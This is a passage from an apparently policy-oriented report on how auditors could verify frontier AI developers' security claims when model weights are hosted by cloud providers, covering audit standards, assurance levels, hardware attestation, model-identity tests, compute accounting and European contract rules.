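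The two examinations differ most when a provider refuses access. In a SOC 2 examination that carves out the provider, the refusal does not affect the auditor's opinion. In the cybersecurity examination, the claim includes the provider's controls. If the auditor could not get enough evidence about them from the developer's monitoring, the provider's own reports or a visit, the auditor would have a scope limitation and would issue a qualified opinion or none. The examination gives the auditor no right of entry to the cloud company, but a developer that signed a contract without that right bears the consequences.

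The reports are also meant for different readers. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, a SOC 2 report is only for people who know the system and how it interacts with its suppliers and customers. The cybersecurity report suits general readers, such as investors and analysts, but gives them less to check because it omits the list of tests and results found in a Type 2 SOC 2 report. A member of the public would therefore get a conclusion about the whole programme but could not see, for example, how many of the cloud company's repairs the auditor had sampled.

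A developer could still leave the cloud out of the examination. According to the comparison, the examination normally covers the whole organisation but may cover a single system, business unit or function. An opinion on the security of a developer's office network would be accurate and would cover every control in that programme, but it would not cover any machine that holds the weights. Readers would therefore have to check which programme the opinion was about. The AICPA's usual control criteria for this examination cover security, availability and confidentiality, but companies may use other suitable criteria, so a developer could write criteria specifically for weights.

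### Relying on the provider's auditor

Financial auditors regularly rely on evidence from companies they did not examine, and their standards specify who is responsible for that evidence. These standards do not govern an examination of AI model security, but they offer two approaches it could follow.

Some financial auditing standards cover companies that use service organizations. International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 402 applies internationally, and AU-C 402 applies to American companies outside the public markets. For public companies, the PCAOB's AS 2601 gives guidance on clients that use a service organization to process certain transactions. Under ISA 402 and AU-C 402, the auditor of a company that outsources its payroll may use the payroll processor's Type 2 report as evidence. The auditor must first be satisfied that the processor's auditor was competent and independent, that the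 report covers a suitable period, and that its tests are relevant to the client's accounts. The auditor must also check that the client operates the controls the processor expects of its customers. If the report doesn't provide enough evidence, the auditor can ask the processor for more through the client, visit the processor, or have another auditor run tests there.

The company's auditor remains responsible for the audit opinion whichever option it chooses. Under ISA 402, a clean opinion on the company's accounts may not refer to the processor's auditor unless a law requires it. If a law does, the opinion must say that the reference does not reduce the responsibility of the company's auditor.

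For a developer and its cloud, this would mean that the developer's auditor reads the cloud company's SOC 2 report, decides whether it is good enough, and then gives an opinion on the whole claim. After a carve-out, readers have to find that report themselves, but here the auditor reads it for them and takes the blame if it was not sufficient. The auditor therefore has a strong reason to notice that the report omits the cluster in Norway or ends three months early. Some auditors would refuse the work, and others would insist on running their own tests at the cloud company. In either case, the developer would learn something about how much its current contract allows it to claim.

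The other model comes from group audits. A parent company's accounts combine those of its subsidiaries, and different firms may audit different subsidiaries. American standards let the parent's auditor divide responsibility with the other auditors. The parent's auditor can state in its report that another auditor examined a particular subsidiary, say how large a part of the group that subsidiary is, and rely on the other auditor's work for that part of the opinion. It may also name the other auditor if it has permission and the other auditor's report appears alongside its own. ISA 600, the international standard on group audits, does not allow this division. The group's auditor may mention the other auditor only if a law requires it, and even then remains responsible for the entire opinion.

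If the American rule applied to a frontier model, the developer's auditor could write that a named firm had examined the cloud company's controls, and that the opinion relied on that firm's report for those controls. This would tell readers more than a carve-out does, because they would know which firm had examined the provider and that the combined opinion covered the whole claim. The developer's auditor would not be responsible for controls that only the other firm had examined.

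The rule suits security poorly for three reasons. First, an auditor can calculate that a subsidiary holds 12% of a group's assets, but nobody can calculate the cloud company's share of a file's security, and one unsupervised administrator there can compromise all of it. Second, American standards require that the other auditor's report have no restrictions on its use. This rules out a SOC 2 report, so the cloud company would have to commission one for general readers, such as a cybersecurity examination. Third, dividing responsibility leaves neither auditor responsible for the boundary between the companies. If neither company supervised the administrators who repair the developer's servers, both auditors could have done good work on their own parts without being responsible for the missing control.

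Under the international rule, ISA 600, the developer's auditor would be responsible for the other auditor's work. That is a better incentive when one weak point can make the whole claim fail, but the rule assumes that the group's auditor can direct and review what the other auditor does. A parent company can order its subsidiary to cooperate. A developer does not control its cloud company, and the cloud company's auditor has no reason to take instructions from the developer's auditor. Without a contract that changed this, the developer's auditor would have the responsibility that ISA 600 imposes but only the evidence that a customer's auditor gets under ISA 402.

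### The whole company as the unit of audit

Brundage and colleagues want a single lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit, including the parts that subcontractors perform. This is closer to ISA 600 than to the American rule, but they start from a different premise, that a frontier AI audit should mainly examine the developer as a company rather than any one model or system.

Their reason is what they call an abstraction error, in which an auditor examines one part correctly but someone then draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. They describe four ways this can happen.

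Portfolio blindness is the mistake of treating a developer's most visible model as typical of all its models. A developer has many others, including research models, versions tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. One example is a model with custom weights that the developer has moved to a data centre under a customer's control. An audit of only the flagship model could find it well guarded while a riskier model runs elsewhere.

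Configuration drift makes a correct finding outdated. Even if the model stays the same, the developer can relax a filter, connect a new tool or route some users to a different model. When a cloud platform resells the model, it may control some of those settings, and an auditor who monitored only the developer's changes would miss the platform's.

The third error comes from assuming that a system is safe if each of its parts is safe. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat and still help with it when software splits the task into innocent-looking steps. Conversely, strong controls around a model can contain a worrying ability. The gap over cloud administrators is an example of the same error in security.

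The last is a boundary mismatch in security, in which a company protects its public product well but its training systems or stored weights badly. Brundage and colleagues say that thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier developers. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the public product's safeguards. An auditor who tested only the public interface would examine only the better-protected part of the company's systems.

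Auditors who use a carve-out state in the report what they left out, so the carve-out is not an abstraction error, but a reader makes one by treating an opinion on the developer's own controls as an opinion on whether anyone could steal the model. Readers who see only a published summary are the most likely to make this mistake. Under the proposal, the public would get only such a summary, with the scope and assurance level stated in a standard form.

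To avoid these errors, the lead auditor is supposed to examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance, which includes who makes decisions and how staff respond to incidents. Examining the hardware means finding out how much computing power the company has, how secure it is and what the company uses it for. An auditor who knows only about announced models may miss a large unannounced training run. A developer that cannot account for its computing power either does not fully understand its own activities or may be misleading the auditor.

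The hardware lens covers the machines that a company "has access to", which would include rented ones. But the proposal is for auditing developers. It leaves out companies that only deploy other firms' systems, and it does not count a company that merely hosts a model-tuning service as a developer. The audit would therefore cover the cloud company's machines, but the cloud company would not be a party to it, and Brundage and colleagues set no rule for how the auditor should get access to the machines.

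### Four levels of assurance

The depth of the audit depends on which of the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) the auditor works to. A higher level requires more time and access and leaves less to take on trust. The table summarises what Brundage and colleagues propose, though they describe the cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access | Example conclusion | What it can miss |
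|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of the model; a few internal documents | In three weeks of testing, no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to draw out; practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed systems; concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Partial view of the model's workings; samples of logs; records of computing use; staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
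| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full view of all models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties; compromised hardware suppliers |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs throughout; short-notice inspections; several independent audit teams | The company kept to agreed limits on tuning for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

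They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year and thought that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. As an early example of AAL-1, they cite METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR looked at the company's methods, test results and descriptions of its safeguards.

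The levels specify what the developer must open to the auditor. The paper does not specify what a cloud company would have to provide at each level, so that has to be inferred from the developer's obligations.

An AAL-1 audit would need almost nothing from the cloud company. The auditor sends questions to the model over the internet and relies on the developer's statement about where it runs. The example conclusion in the table is about a property of the model, so it depends little on the cloud company's physical security. If customers can also buy the model through a cloud platform, the auditor should open an ordinary account there and repeat some of the tests, since the platform may use different filters.

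At AAL-2, the auditor is supposed to see how the developer allocated its computing power. The cloud company's records are useful here because it has billed the developer for that power. The auditor could write to the cloud company to confirm how many processors the developer rented, where and for how long, just as a financial auditor writes to a bank to confirm a balance rather than relying on the client's copy of the statement. The paper's list of possible access includes enquiries with outside parties about the existence and extent of an engagement, which may be the closest it comes to such a request. The developer's consent should be enough for a letter like this, and the cloud company would not have to let anyone into its buildings.

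At AAL-2, the auditor also develops a statistical signature from the model's answers to check that the model under test is the one customers use. The auditor could apply this check from outside to a copy on a resale platform, without the platform's help. The check cannot show whether anyone else has copied the weights there. At this level, a claim that no outsider has done so would still rest on the cloud company's SOC 2 report or its own assurance.

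AAL-3 would require much more, because the auditor may examine any system, process or decision. The developer can grant that authority over its own offices and accounts but not over the cloud company's. To give the example conclusion honestly, the auditor would need ongoing usage records from every cloud company the developer rents from, and some way to find any the developer had not disclosed. A training run on an undisclosed provider's machines would not appear in the other providers' records. The audit would include systematic tracking of computing use, known as compute accounting, and the auditor would also need to interview the cloud staff who administer the developer's machines.

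At AAL-4, the cloud company would effectively become a second subject of the audit. The methods at this level include unannounced inspections, destroying sample chips to look for tampering, and hardware attestation. When the developer rents its machines, the cloud company owns the chips, directs the guards, and may house other customers in the same building. Brundage and colleagues intend this level to rule out deception by the audited company, but a developer and a cloud company that have invested in each other could deceive an auditor together. The inspectors would therefore have to doubt the cloud company too, and could not treat its records as independent evidence.

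An auditor could complete the work at the two levels the paper recommends for now without entering a cloud company's building. The argument for auditing the whole company implies that audits should cover the provider's controls, but the audits it proposes for the near future would mostly take those controls on trust. An auditor could still do more than the level requires. The levels describe the audit as a whole, and nothing in the proposal prevents an AAL-2 auditor from inspecting one data centre because the developer has made a strong claim about its weights. Someone would have to pay for the inspection, and the table's estimates include no separate figure for work at a provider.

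### One audit for many customers

One argument for a carve-out is that it avoids repeated visits by customers' auditors, which are already a realistic prospect among frontier developers. Habryka notes that Microsoft, one of OpenAI's cloud suppliers, has also begun to offer Anthropic's Claude. If both developers chose the inclusive method, two sets of auditors would ask Microsoft about the same guards, firmware and administrators. If six developers each rented from the same four cloud companies, they would need 24 examinations.

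Banks met this problem when they moved their systems to the cloud, and some now audit together. In a pooled audit, several customers of one provider agree on what to test, send one team and share the results. The European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines on outsourcing allow this, and a group of European banks and insurers, the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, has examined large cloud companies this way. For the six developers, pooling would reduce 24 examinations to four. If one pooled examination cost $3 million (an illustrative figure), each developer's share would be $500,000. That is about the estimated price of an entire AAL-1 audit, so the work would still be expensive, though large developers could afford it.

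The team could test the perimeter of a site, the vetting of technicians and the destruction of failed drives once for all developers, but it would have to test the approvals for repairs to each developer's servers and the deletion of each developer's backup copies separately. A pooled report would therefore need a common part for all the developers' auditors and a confidential part for each one. The common part alone would give a developer little more than the cloud company's existing SOC 2 report does.

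A more permanent version of the same idea would be a shared examiner, one firm that examines a cloud company every year for all the frontier developers that use it. The developers' auditors would rely on its report. Unlike the cloud company's SOC 2 auditor, the shared examiner would choose its tests based on what the developers claim about their models. It could also draw samples from the cloud company's unedited records, which would address the objection about shared buildings better than a visit from each tenant's auditor.

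Concentrating the work in one firm has risks. An examiner who knows how many processors each developer has installed knows a good deal about its plans, and Brundage and colleagues report a concern that information could pass between AI companies that share an auditor. They suggest dividing sensitive work so that different auditors see different parts of it. The examiner could assign a separate team to each developer's confidential tests. An error would also spread further, since one careless examination of a cloud company could undermine six opinions. A second firm could repeat a sample of the tests each year, much as the paper proposes that an oversight body have someone else repeat some audits.

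Funding the examiner is a harder problem, because one that earned most of its fees from a single cloud company would be reluctant to lose that client. The paper cites Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, and notes that in other fields concern begins when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. If the developers paid instead, the examiner would depend less on the cloud company, but the developers also want a favourable report. They might still prefer a strict examiner, because they have more to lose from a stolen model than the cloud company does. None of these arrangements helps if the cloud company refuses to take part. European banks have had an advantage there because their regulators expect them to secure audit rights in their contracts.

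Under the approach of ISA 402, each developer's auditor would still be responsible for deciding whether the shared report supported that developer's claim. The report might show that the cloud company reviews its administrators' actions within a week, which would be enough to support a claim about detecting theft but not one about preventing it. Pooling also requires several customers at the same site. A developer that is the only tenant of a large training cluster has nobody to share the cost with. But the cloud company has no other tenants' secrets to protect there, so an ordinary inclusive examination is easiest to arrange at such a site.

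## Checking the provider's machines by technical means

An examination of the cloud company still depends mostly on records that people keep. Those records might show that nobody supervised the administrators who repair servers, but they could not prove that no administrator had ever copied the weights from a server's memory. Verification researchers would rather encrypt the server's memory, so that administrators cannot read the data in it, and have the server's chip supply signed evidence that the memory is encrypted. They also look for evidence in the model's answers and the chips' power use. With these methods, the auditor would rely less on the cloud company's account of what its staff did.

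### Hardware attestation step by step

Suppose a developer wants to load its model onto a rented server in Norway, but only if the server runs software the developer has approved. Hardware attestation lets the developer check the software before releasing the key that decrypts the weights. The procedure has seven steps, based on the account in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026).

1. The chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip during manufacture. The chip derives a private signing key and a matching public key from them.
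2. The chip maker publishes a certificate for the public key, which lets anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
3. As the server starts, each layer of firmware and software measures the next before handing control to it. A measurement is a hash, a short number computed from the software that changes if anyone alters the software.
4. The developer sends the server a fresh random number as a challenge. Without it, the cloud company could send back an old report from before someone tampered with the server.
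5. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements and the random number, and the server returns it.
6. The developer checks the signature and the random number, and compares the measurements with the values that approved software should produce.
7. If everything matches, the developer releases the key that decrypts the weights. If anything differs, the server gets no key.

On AI servers, this check must cover the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model as well as the main processor. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes one online service that stores the expected values for its GPUs and another that compares a GPU's reported values with them. Intel runs a separate verifier for its own processors.

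Confidential computing combines attestation with encrypted memory. Each time a protected area, called an enclave, starts, the chip creates a temporary key. It uses the key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory and destroys the key when the enclave stops. The cloud company's software never has this key, so an administrator who copies the memory during a repair gets unreadable data.

An auditor could test much of this without entering the cloud company's building, because the developer operates the key service. The auditor could use a program to check that a valid report preceded every key release from January to June, whereas an audit of repair records would normally cover only a sample. The auditor could also ask the developer to start a server with altered software and see whether the key service refuses to release a key.

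A matching hash means little unless someone knows what the software behind it does, so the expected values need checking too. Trask and colleagues recommend software that any outsider can rebuild from public source code to get the same hash. The lowest layers of firmware are secret, however, so users have to trust the chip maker for those. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one version of the technology, adds that attestation proves which code the server loaded but not that the code is correct. The server would still pass every check if the approved program had a flaw that let outsiders download the weights.

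### Overheads and scale

Confidential computing now slows inference only slightly, but it slows training noticeably more. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work with and without the protection on a single machine with eight B200 GPUs. Inference lost about 1–3% of its speed with a good configuration and 30–40% with poorly configured software. Training lost 10–13%. Calculation inside each GPU hardly slowed down. The training slowdown came from encrypting the data that GPUs constantly exchange. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, a 10% loss would be equivalent to switching off 10,000 of them.

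Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, but their inference figures are in line with work on the previous generation of chips. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) measured losses of 4–8% on H100 GPUs, and the losses shrank as the workload grew.

Scale is a bigger uncertainty. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) called the lack of support for several GPUs at once the technology's central limitation. The B200 results show that this no longer holds for GPUs in one machine. However, Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines, and a frontier training run uses thousands of machines. They also assumed the system was secure and tested only its speed. For now, a developer has good evidence that the loss of speed from protecting finished weights is acceptable on inference servers, where most copies are, but much less evidence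 about training clusters.

### Evaluations inside an enclave

An evaluator can also test a model inside an enclave. The developer doesn't want to hand over its weights, and the evaluator doesn't want the developer to see the questions and train on them. If both send encrypted files to an enclave whose software they have checked, neither sees the other's files.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that also connects the test to later use of the model. The enclave signs a statement linking the model's hash, the test's hash and the score. A customer who later sends a question to the model in another enclave gets a signed statement that the answer came from the model with that score. The prototype demonstrated the design but was not a practical service. Running a compressed model with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors, it produced about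 1.8 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on an unprotected GPU.

A 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of test data. In a later test by Trask and colleagues, Google DeepMind loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model, into an enclave with one H100 GPU. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) supplied unused prompts from a private safety benchmark, on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks, and judged the answers itself. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second private test.

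The pilot shows that two organisations will put valuable secrets into the same enclave, which is an advance. It is a weaker test of an outside provider, because Google developed the model, owned the cloud, and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI knew that it could not inspect all of Google's code for running the model, and accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system to reproduce its hash. If a different company had owned the cloud, the developer and the evaluator would each have had a stronger reason to insist on a separate verifier. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now hold such tests back more than computing costs do.

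### What the auditor still has to trust

Auditors must still trust the owner of the building that houses the servers. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that the technology's design assumes the cloud company may tamper with the server through the software it operates, but will not physically attack the chips. The same company usually operates the software and has physical control of the chips. Researchers with physical access have published practical attacks on current designs, which the primer takes as confirmation that the technology does not protect against such attacks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) likewise says that users must evaluate the physical setting separately from the attestation.

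Confidential computing shortens the list of controls that a developer assumes its provider operates. An administrator can no longer read the weights with ordinary software tools. A technician with the right equipment and enough time alone with the server might be able to, so the auditor still needs evidence about guards, cameras, staff vetting and who may open the machines.

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an attestation report identifies the processor and the software but gives no evidence of where the processor is. A genuine chip in an attacker's workshop could pass the same checks as one in a guarded data centre. The paper proposes tying the report to a known data centre, on the assumption that a cloud company would lose more from a damaged reputation than it could gain from an attack. That assumption is reasonable for a bank's records, but less so when the cloud company also develops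 frontier models and would benefit directly from a rival's weights.

An attacker can also exploit the customer's connection to the server. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes how researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could redirect this connection to a compromised machine after the customer had verified a legitimate one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected systems in use, including one that Meta runs for WhatsApp. An auditor who sees a valid report should therefore ask how the developer knows that the weights went to the machine that produced it.

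Attestation also requires trusting the chip maker. If it mishandles its certification keys, someone could forge reports that look genuine. NVIDIA also hosts the expected values for its chips, so an error there could make the wrong software pass. According to Trask and colleagues, a cloud company and a chip maker would have to collude to defeat an enclave. That safeguard is useful when they are separate companies, but Schnabl and colleagues' prototype used Amazon's own enclave technology in Amazon's cloud, so one company filled both roles. In accountants' terms, the chip maker may be another subservice organization. An opinion that relies on attestation should name it and say whether anyone has examined how it protects its keys.

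### Whether customers get the model that was tested

A cloud platform that resells a model might serve a cheaper version or misconfigure the right one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the original weights. Such problems can be accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug in Anthropic's own service that degraded its models' answers for weeks before anyone noticed.

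Some tests need only the model's answers. *One Token Is Enough* asks a model the same everyday question many times and compares the distribution of its one-token replies with that of the model the provider claims to run. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses only the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show customers.

DiFR is more exact but requires a trusted copy of the model. At each step, a language model gives every possible token a score. The software adds random noise to each score, after multiplying the noise by a setting that controls randomness, and chooses the token with the highest total. The noise is generated from a number called a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can repeat the calculation on the trusted copy. The verifier then subtracts the total for the token that the provider returned from the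 highest total in its own calculation. The difference is zero when both chose the same token, and usually small when the choices differ only because the two machines' chips round numbers differently. A large average difference suggests that the provider used another model or a wrong setting.

In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the method could detect 4-bit quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. With 300 tokens of output, or roughly 200 English words, the method ranked a quantized sample as more suspicious than an honest one over 99.9% of the time. A small change in the randomness setting was harder to detect when the provider and verifier used different chips.

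An auditor also has to decide how many requests to test. Suppose a platform sends 1% of requests to another model and each test identifies the model perfectly. The chance that n random requests all miss the substitution is 0.99^n. For a 95% chance of catching it, that has to be 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1, so the auditor needs 299 requests.

The number of requests the auditor needs does not depend on how many the platform handles, as *IMMACULATE* (2026) notes in a similar calculation. A less reliable test would require more requests, with 598 needed if each test recognised the substitute only half the time. A test that wrongly flagged one honest answer in a thousand would have about a 26% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 299 requests.

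The calculation also assumes that the requests are a random sample of the traffic the claim covers. An auditor who tests only from London would miss a cheaper model served in Brazil. Above all, the provider must not be able to recognise the auditor's requests, or it could send those to the right model and the rest elsewhere. Using ordinary customer accounts helps to disguise them. A better method is to collect questions and answers from willing customers and choose which to check afterwards, since by then the provider has already answered. DiFR allows this if the customers also have the seeds, or if they used a setting with no randomness.

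*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concluded that no software test reliably catches a determined provider under all conditions, and that attested hardware gives the strongest protection if providers adopt it. Some providers have begun to adopt it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes which versions of the model and its instructions it has approved.

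Another method is a cryptographic proof that the provider ran the calculation correctly, which requires no trust in a chip maker. However, Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 803 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model, which is far too slow for a commercial service.

After 299 clean results, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that at least 99% of requests went to the tested model, but not that every customer received it. A platform that answers a billion requests a day could still be sending almost ten million of them to another model.

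### Compute accounting

Testing a known model cannot reveal one that the developer has never mentioned. Auditors can look for undeclared models through compute accounting, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes as measuring how much computing someone used and checking that declared work accounts for nearly all of it. The auditor can take the total from the cloud company's billing records and compare it with the developer's list of training runs and other work.

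Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips for a year and its declared work accounts for 97% of them. That leaves 3,000 chips unexplained. If each can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, a year of about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds gives:

3,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The unexplained 3% of the chips could complete almost four runs of that size in a year. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, uses a threshold of 10^26, as did an earlier American executive order. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), that order required reports on large training runs until its repeal in January 2025. The unexplained chips could complete only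 38% of a 10^26 run in a year. The auditor would have to account for more than 99.2% of the chips to rule out a hidden run of 10^25 operations, and about 92% to rule out one of 10^26.

Even 97% is optimistic, because the number of operations per chip-hour varies. Baker and colleagues say that chips can run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their theoretical speed, and that about 50% is common in training. If the auditor assumes 50% and an honest developer achieves 40%, the declared runs will account for only 80% of the chip-hours. The unexplained fifth would be enough for a hidden run of about 2.5 × 10^26 operations. Chips also repeat some calculations to save memory. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a developer declares a run of 10^25 operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

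An auditor can narrow the gap by using the speeds in the developer's training logs and re-running short parts of the training to check them. This should work with a developer that is careless but honest. A developer that wanted to hide a run could exaggerate how inefficient its declared runs were, and the auditor would then need evidence of what the chips were doing.

The cloud company could supply some of the evidence. Rahman and Tajdari trained a program to recognise AI training from nine readings that NVIDIA chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. It classified 98.2% of workloads correctly across nine types of GPU, without access to the tenant's model or data. Its accuracy fell to 43–87% on the hardest disguised workloads. The cloud company also has to protect the readings from tampering, so the auditor needs a separate instrument if the company itself is under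 suspicion.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a sensor clamped to a GPU's power supply. The monitoring program learned the electrical pattern of the permitted work and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, if the operator interferes with the recording of permitted work, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of failure. The test used one GPU and a small model of 168 million parameters. At that false-alarm rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would raise about 270,000 false alarms a day. A large hidden run would occupy many chips together, so an auditor could look for alarms that coincide, but nobody has shown that this works on a real cluster.

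All of this applies only to clusters the auditor knows about, not to chips rented from an undisclosed provider.

### Proof of training

Compute accounting can show that a declared run would have used about the right number of chips, but not that the run produced the model in question or used the declared data. Researchers are trying to establish both from a record made during training, an approach called proof-of-training.

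*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every update to the model in a signed chain. Each entry contains compact fingerprints of the weights before and after the update and of the data used for it. Changing an old entry breaks the chain. The system also replays a random sample of updates to check that the declared procedure turns the earlier weights into the later ones. The final fingerprint must match the finished model. With the system, training took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory.

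Earlier methods had worse problems. Liu and Sharma say that cryptographic proofs of each update are usually too slow, and *OVIG* (2026) also finds them computationally demanding and hard to use for large models. Other methods look for traces of the declared data in the model's behaviour, but finding those traces does not rule out that undeclared data was also used.

The largest model Liu and Sharma tested had about 2 billion parameters, and a trillion-parameter model would be 500 times as large. Their practical version also assumes that the trainer cannot forge or alter a disguised program that signs the records. If the method worked at full scale, an auditor could check how a model was trained without trusting the company that owned the machines. The cloud company's records would still matter for finding runs that the developer had not declared.

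### Claims that technical evidence can support

The methods are at very different stages, so an auditor would have to choose among them claim by claim.

| Claim | Evidence | Readiness | Main remaining assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server ran approved software when it received the key to the weights | Hardware attestation | Usable now | The chip maker protected its keys; the weights went to the server that passed the check |
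| Cloud administrators could not read the weights with ordinary software tools | Confidential computing | Usable now for inference on one machine; unproven for large training clusters | Nobody attacked the chips physically; the approved software has no serious flaw |
| The model achieved a stated score on a secret test | Evaluation in an enclave | Pilots on one GPU | Someone independent verified the attestation and the code |
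| At least 99% of a platform's requests went to the tested model | Identity tests on a random sample | Usable now with a trusted copy of the model | The provider could not recognise the tests |
| The developer rented a stated number of chip-hours from a named provider | The provider's billing records | Usable now | The records are honest and complete |
| No undeclared run above 10^25 operations took place on known clusters | Compute accounting with sensors or telemetry | Research | The auditor can explain almost all chip use |
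| The model learned only from the declared data | Proof of training | Research, up to about 2 billion parameters | The trainer could not forge the record |

None of these methods can prove that nobody copied the weights. Attestation and encrypted memory can block some ways of copying them, but the auditor needs other evidence about people with physical access to the machines and about the developer's own staff, who may have legitimate access to the decrypted files. Most of the methods also require the provider to offer servers with confidential computing, keep detailed usage records, let someone attach a sensor, or help in some other way. A developer can choose a cloud company that agrees to this, if one has enough chips available.

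## Placing duties on the provider by law or contract

All the methods described so far depend on the cloud company's cooperation, which the developer's auditor cannot compel. If the company refuses to show its repair records, the auditor can qualify the opinion or withdraw, but either step hurts the developer and has little effect on the cloud company. A law or contract could give the cloud company duties of its own.

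### The limits of a client's auditor

If the auditor gains access and finds that nobody oversees the administrators who repair the servers, the developer can complain, narrow its public claim, or spend months moving to another host. Neither the developer nor the auditor can order the cloud company to fix the problem, but a supervisor (a public body with legal powers over the company) might be able to. The auditor also normally owes the client confidentiality, so other developers hosted in the same building might never hear about the problem. A supervisor could act for all of them at once.

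A supervisor could also see how much depends on one company, while each developer's auditor sees only that developer's exposure. If four of six frontier developers keep copies of their weights with the same host, one flaw in the host's system for administrative access exposes all four developers' models.

However, supervisors do not give opinions on developers' claims. If a supervisor concluded that a cloud company controlled its administrators well, the developer's auditor could use that conclusion only if the supervisor shared it in enough detail to show which sites and months it covered. Contractual audit rights, which European financial law uses alongside supervision, let the developer's own auditor collect exactly the evidence the claim needs. But they help only that developer, and only if the cloud company agreed to them.

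### Contract terms under Europe's financial rules

Article 30 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lists terms that banks, insurers and other financial companies must include in their contracts with technology providers. The duty falls on these companies, but a cloud provider that rejects the terms cannot expect their business.

Every such contract must describe the service, name the countries where the provider performs it and stores data, and oblige the provider to cooperate with the bank's supervisors. The terms are stricter if the service supports a critical or important function, roughly one whose failure would seriously damage the bank's business or its compliance with the law. For these services, the contract must cover access and audit as follows:

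- The bank, anyone it appoints and its supervisor have unrestricted rights to enter, inspect and audit, and to copy important documents on site.
- No other contract or policy may obstruct those rights in practice.
- If an audit would affect other customers' rights, the bank and the provider may agree on another form of assurance.
- The provider must cooperate fully with inspections, and must give details of their scope, procedure and frequency.

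The third term deals with shared data halls. It lets the parties replace a visit with something else if the bank agrees.

Under a supplementary regulation, a bank may use the provider's existing audit reports and join pooled audits, but for critical functions it may not rely solely on the provider's reports over time. The bank must check that the reports are current and cover the systems and controls that matter to it. The contract must also let the bank ask for reports with a wider scope and carry out its own audit. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could use its cloud company's SOC 2 report but would need a right to have any cluster missing from that report added to the next one.

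DORA also covers subcontractors. The contract must state whether the provider may subcontract a critical service and on what conditions. Under detailed rules adopted in 2025, the provider must notify the bank of material changes to its subcontracting. The bank can object, and it can terminate the contract if the provider goes ahead anyway. The subcontractor must grant the bank and its supervisors the same rights of access as the provider does. A bank can therefore secure a right to inspect a cloud company's subcontractor, which most of an AI developer's customers could not do. European supervisors had also wanted banks to monitor the whole chain of subcontractors, but the European Commission rejected that part of their draft because it went beyond what DORA authorised.

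### Direct oversight in Europe and Britain

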